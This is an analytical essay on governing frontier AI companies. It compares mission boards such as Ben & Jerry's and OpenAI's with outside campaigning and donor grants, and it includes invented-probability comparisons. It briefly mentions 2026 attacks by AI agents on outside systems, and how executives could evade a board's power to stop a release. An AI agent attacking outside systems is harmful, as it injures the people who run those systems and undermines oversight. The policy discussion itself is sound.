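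Shareholder votes matter less when a company gives a mission board the power to overrule its investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call the members of such a board "self-appointed mission guardians", because they choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of profit. They know of only three companies where guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. (The Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk also answer to charitable bodies, but those bodies' missions fit well with making money.)

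Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To close the deal, it agreed to an eleven-member board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. The board guarded the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

The board and Unilever argued in private for about twenty years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory whose loss would have devastated the local economy. If that's right, the board had the kind of quiet influence that defenders of AI companies' boards say those boards have.

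In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided that the company should stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law forbade its local licensee from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories, so Ben & Jerry's announced that it would let his license expire. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the board's wishes.

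At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of its market value within days, though it had also reported disappointing results. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The board sued, settled, and sued again. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, and the new owner introduced a term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The rest of the independent directors resigned soon afterward. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

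Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. They think OpenAI's old board did the same when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. Most critics of mission boards worry that the boards will give in to investors, but boards can also fail by doing too much.

Two failures are too few to show how often such boards fail, and the authors say that these boards might work well elsewhere. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong. A loss to investors doesn't prove that the guardians failed, since their job is to give up some profit when the mission requires it. The stronger evidence is that neither board got what it wanted.

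Both boards failed partly because the other side could get around them. The Ben & Jerry's directors could object to a license, but Unilever could hand over the business. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, his staff could follow him to Microsoft. A committee with the power to stop an AI release could have the same problem if executives could still use the model inside the company or let a partner sell it.

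The Ben & Jerry's board also had a vague mandate. Its founding documents listed goals such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. Fried and Reiter think taking a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside those goals. A power to stop AI releases on safety grounds is narrower, though people can still disagree about which releases are unsafe.

Meta's Oversight Board has a much narrower job and has avoided any comparable fight. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on posts and more than 300 recommendations that Meta can reject. By the board's count, Meta has at least partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations. That is a high rate, but Meta can adopt part of a recommendation without accepting the expensive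 part, and restoring a post costs it almost nothing.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies with funding they can't revoke and members they can remove only for cause. Those protections would have helped the Ben & Jerry's directors, who lost their seats when a new owner changed the rules.

### How AI differs

Few companies build frontier AI, which could make it easier to copy INPO. The heads of five companies can meet in one room, and each can see whether the others are keeping their word. But persuading most of them may not be enough, because a careful AI developer may protect nobody if a rival releases an equally dangerous model. A food company that keeps its cage-free promise, by contrast, helps its own hens even if no competitor does the same. If each of five developers had an independent 18% chance of agreeing to an investor's request, there would be a 63% chance that at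 least one agreed, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that all five did.

The small number of frontier AI developers also limits what anyone can learn by studying them. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with more than a thousand other companies. With five developers, one unusual chief executive could explain the whole difference between those that adopted a policy and those that didn't.

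Delay hurts AI developers more than it hurt most of these companies. A nuclear utility that closed a plant for repairs usually kept its customers, because they had no other supplier, and regulators often let it recover the costs through electricity bills. An AI developer that waits three months may lose its customers to a better model. Peer pressure worked on utilities, but for AI developers it would probably have to be backed by a law or an agreement that made rivals wait too.

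The chemical and nuclear industries also had a chance to learn from disasters. Bhopal was a catastrophe for the people who lived there, and Three Mile Island ruined a reactor, but both industries survived and changed their practices. Nuclear utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island had frightened them all. An AI disaster could leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so developers may have to act on smaller warnings, such as the Hugging Face incident of 2026. It's easier to disagree about what such warnings mean, and a company that wants to carry on can treat each one as a bug it has already fixed.

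Outsiders also have much less to measure at AI companies. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Inspectors can count hens in a barn and emergency shutdowns at a reactor, but no public register shows how many days a company tested a model, which warnings its managers overruled, or what its most capable models do inside the company before release.

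## How should donors and individuals choose between the two?

Donors have to choose without good measurements of how well either approach works. In 2017, knowing even less than donors do today, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million to try to make AI development safer. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, also joined OpenAI's board.

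### What the money was for

OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years to spend as it liked, and Karnofsky and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

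Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, so it valued a close relationship more than any single line of research, because the relationship would help it react to whatever happened.

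Open Philanthropy already had close ties to OpenAI when it made the grant. It disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis now run Anthropic, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Karnofsky clearly had useful contacts, but outsiders couldn't tell how far friendship had influenced the grant.

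Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) objected in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. He argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted the approval of a leading funder of AI safety. One reader replied that nobody seemed to think the grant made OpenAI safer. Hoffman answered that he was worried that people choosing where to put their resources a year later would take the grant as an endorsement.

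OpenAI's nonprofit raised $130.5 million in donations, far less than the $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy supplied about 23% of that total. The first year's $10 million was nearly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. The grant's relative size weakens Hoffman's argument that OpenAI mainly wanted approval, but it strengthens his objection that a large grant would help expand an organization he thought was making AI more dangerous. OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant, though it might have needed commercial investors before 2019.

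### What did the board seat achieve?

Karnofsky held a large share of the board's votes at first. After Elon Musk left in early 2018, OpenAI listed only four directors: Karnofsky, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. By 2021 there were nine. Karnofsky left that year because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded a competitor.

Open Philanthropy's account of the grant doesn't mention a right to name his successor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in 2021 and was one of the directors who lost their seats after dismissing Altman in 2023.

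OpenAI made two important commitments while Karnofsky was a director. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. In 2019 OpenAI put its new for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' profits. OpenAI has since removed the cap, and the nonprofit now has weaker control. Karnofsky may have been essential to these commitments or may have had little to do with them.

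Open Philanthropy planned a detailed review of its partnership with OpenAI after three years. One of the main questions was whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published an answer, which is a pity, because few other donors have tried anything like this.

Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for the dangers, but he called the claim that OpenAI had done net harm "highly debatable." He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and took the risks more seriously than whatever company would have existed in its place.

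By July 2025 he had become less positive about unusual governance structures in general. He said he had liked them partly because almost nothing else in AI safety seemed solid at the time.

The seat lasted about four years and may have helped create a structure that still partly exists. Whether that was worth $30 million depends on how much Karnofsky contributed and how much the money sped OpenAI up, and nobody has good estimates of either.

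### The case for going inside

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and explained why in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He thinks a leading developer can invent safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract recruits by being responsible so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too, and tell the world what its most powerful models do. An insider can also try out an idea, find the many ways it fails, and fix them, whereas an outsider might campaign for years for something that doesn't work.

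Companies can also act faster than legislatures, where interested groups fight over each line of a bill. Karnofsky's favorite example is the campaign for cage-free eggs, which he considers Open Philanthropy's most successful program. Outsiders ran that campaign, so it is a good argument for putting pressure on companies but little help in deciding whether to work for one.

Many people think it is wrong to join a race that everyone would like to slow down. Karnofsky replies that plenty of people in AI don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the dangers or don't mind them. He says Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

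He now looks a little too pessimistic about the rivals, since the heads of OpenAI and xAI have publicly welcomed the idea of slowing down together. They may not mean it, but if they do, an agreement is more achievable than he thought. He is probably still right that one company leaving wouldn't slow the others much, because the leading companies are so close together.

Karnofsky has a large financial interest in this argument. His interviewer guessed that his family's stake in Anthropic was worth tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. At the closing price on 30 November 2026, his wife's shares were worth about $25 billion. He told listeners to consider the incentives of anyone who works at an AI company, and not to trust people like him. He also said that much of a nonprofit's value is its neutrality, which he couldn't provide wherever he worked. Someone without his ties could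 provide it, and so would give up more by joining a company.

### The case for staying outside

The 2024 essay *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* argues that safety advocates should treat AI developers like any other big business, because investors and suppliers of computing power will force any company at the frontier to maximize profit. A company therefore won't keep paying a policy team whose proposals could hurt its business. Even honest team members can learn to avoid ideas that their employer would dislike, partly to protect their salaries and their influence.

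The essay calls such policy work corporate lobbying, and the companies do lobby. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company lobbied on AI safety standards, among other topics, and its lobbying team's leaked draft bill fell far short of its chief executive's essays. But the essay goes too far in claiming that companies always put profit first, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back models at some cost.

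Outsiders can ask for things that a company would be embarrassed to ask for. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic was right not to call for an AI licensing system a few years ago, because it wouldn't have got one and would have lost credibility. The MONITOR Act now proposes something similar. Advocates can promote such an idea early and wait for the politics to change. Karnofsky would add that new evidence or a frightening incident is more likely to change the politics than more people speaking up, and the attacks by AI agents on outside systems in 2026 seem to have changed them more than years of essays did.

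The essay makes an exception for technical safety research, because companies want products that work reliably. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt opposes even such research at the leading laboratories. Remmelt also complained that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs there. 80,000 Hours replied that working at a laboratory, even in a non-safety role, could be the best career step for some of its readers.

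The two sides agree on more than these arguments suggest. Karnofsky sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy. Christiano, who has now chosen the inside route twice, also thinks an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. They disagree with the outsiders mostly about what one more person should do, or one more grant should fund, now.

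### Four objections to both routes

*Capture* means that people come to serve the organization they were meant to restrain. It's the obvious danger for insiders who own shares in the company, but an advocacy group can have a similar problem if its donors' wealth depends on AI companies. The insiders' conflict is usually worse, because the company pays them directly and can fire them.

Insiders also lend a company legitimacy. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, tried to limit this by publishing his disagreements with the company before he started. He wrote that he worries more about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic and might push harder for regulation, but most people will see only that a respected critic took the job. Outside evaluators also lend a company legitimacy when it advertises that it gives them access.

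*Ignorance of internal facts* hurts outsiders most, since they may spend years demanding a safeguard that a company already has or that doesn't work. But even OpenAI's old board was poorly informed, by Toner's account, and an engineer at a large developer may know little about what other teams are doing.

Either route can provoke a political backlash. Industry responded to campaigns for regulation with super PACs, and safety-minded directors lost their seats over the attempt to remove Altman. An outside campaign can usually survive a defeat and try again with the next legislature, but a director who loses a board fight may not get another chance.

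### A comparison in numbers

Suppose a donor can spend the same amount on a board seat at one developer or on a campaign for a law that covers five. Suppose also that a safety policy is worth the same at each company. With invented probabilities, the two options compare as follows:

Inside: 0.5 (the seat lasts) × 0.1 (the vote is decisive) × 0.3 (the decision holds) = 0.015 company policies

Outside: 0.05 (the law passes) × 0.2 (share due to the grant) × 5 companies × 0.6 (compliance) = 0.03 company policies

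The campaign does twice as much good on average, although either grant will most likely achieve nothing. If the chance that a board's decision holds were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the two grants would have the same expected value, 0.03. A legal agreement like the one behind OpenAI's safety committee might raise the chance by that much.

The least certain inputs are the chance that the vote is decisive and the share of the law due to the grant, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. There is also very little evidence on whether costly board decisions hold. Donors can better estimate how long directors stay and how often similar bills pass.

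The size of the board gives a rough idea of how often one vote matters. If each of the other directors has an independent 20% chance of supporting an expensive delay, one more supporter is decisive about 10% of the time on a board of four, which needs three votes. On a board of nine, which needs five, the figure is about 5%. By this measure, the growth of OpenAI's board roughly halved the chance that Karnofsky's vote would be decisive. This calculation leaves out a director's ability to persuade colleagues before a vote.

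The assumption that a policy is worth the same at each company that adopts it can be badly wrong. Karnofsky compares protecting models against theft with protecting them against sabotage. If ten companies have equally capable models and three make theirs impossible to steal, a hostile state can still steal one from the other seven. But if three companies protect their models against sabotage, the world benefits from having three models it can trust, even if attackers sabotage the other seven.

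So a board seat at one company makes more sense for the second kind of safeguard, which works without rivals' help, and a law makes more sense when one careless company can defeat the safeguard. Even a law may not be enough, because all five companies would have to comply. If each independently has a 60% chance of complying, the chance that all five will is about 8%. The grant's chance of bringing about a law that all five obey is then roughly 1 in 1,300.

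These sums also leave out possible harm. The outside grant has a 1% chance of producing the law. If it has the same chance of provoking a weak federal law that overrides equally valuable state rules, its expected value is zero. A board seat can do similar damage if a respected director makes a company look safe enough to leave unregulated. Karnofsky thinks that almost any work on AI could backfire and that people usually overestimate how likely theirs is to help.

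### How the routes affect each other

A donor can treat the two options as complementary. California's SB 53 built on frameworks that insiders had written. It gives directors a better chance of enforcing their decisions, because executives can't lawfully ignore their company's framework. Karnofsky thinks much of the remaining work is deciding exactly what to ask companies to do. Insiders can find out which safeguards are practical, and campaigners can then press the companies that haven't adopted them.

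Confidentiality limits this cooperation, because a director who sees an alarming test result usually can't show it to a campaigner. Criticizing the company in public can also weaken a director's position. In 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, and Altman complained to her about it a few weeks before the board dismissed him.

The routes also compete for people. The 2024 essay argues that talented policy specialists would be more useful in government or independent groups than in a company's policy team. Carlsmith accepts that too much of the field's talent may be going to Anthropic, and that this could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticize the company. He joined anyway because he thought he was unusually well suited to help design Claude's character.

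### Before committing

Anyone offered a board seat should bargain before accepting it. If Hoffman is right that the company wants a respected name, the candidate has the most bargaining power before the appointment is announced. The candidate should ask whether the board can stop a release or only replace people, and whether directors can talk to safety staff without management in the room. Other useful questions are how executives could get around a board decision and whether a director who resigns may explain why.

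Carlsmith's preparations are a good model for a prospective employee. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself. If this arrangement stopped working, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see the company's shares lose value. It's best to settle such conditions before starting, because colleagues and money may gradually change what seems reasonable.

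A prospective employee should also ask who would get the job otherwise. If the next candidate would do it 80% as well, taking the job adds only the remaining 20%, and the prospective employee might add more at an evaluator that can't fill its vacancies.

A donor considering something like the 2017 grant should ask what influence will remain when the money runs out. Ideally, someone without friends at the company would negotiate the terms. The donor should also write down what would count as success, set a date for an outside review, and promise to publish the review even if its findings are embarrassing. If making the grant would leave the donor feeling unable to fund the company's critics, the donor should count that as a serious drawback.

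Campaigners should decide before negotiations start, while they aren't yet tempted to call any bill a victory, which parts of their proposal they would give up and which version of the law would be worse than none. They should also talk to people who have worked on safety inside the companies, since a former employee may be able to tell them quickly that their favorite safeguard is easy to evade.
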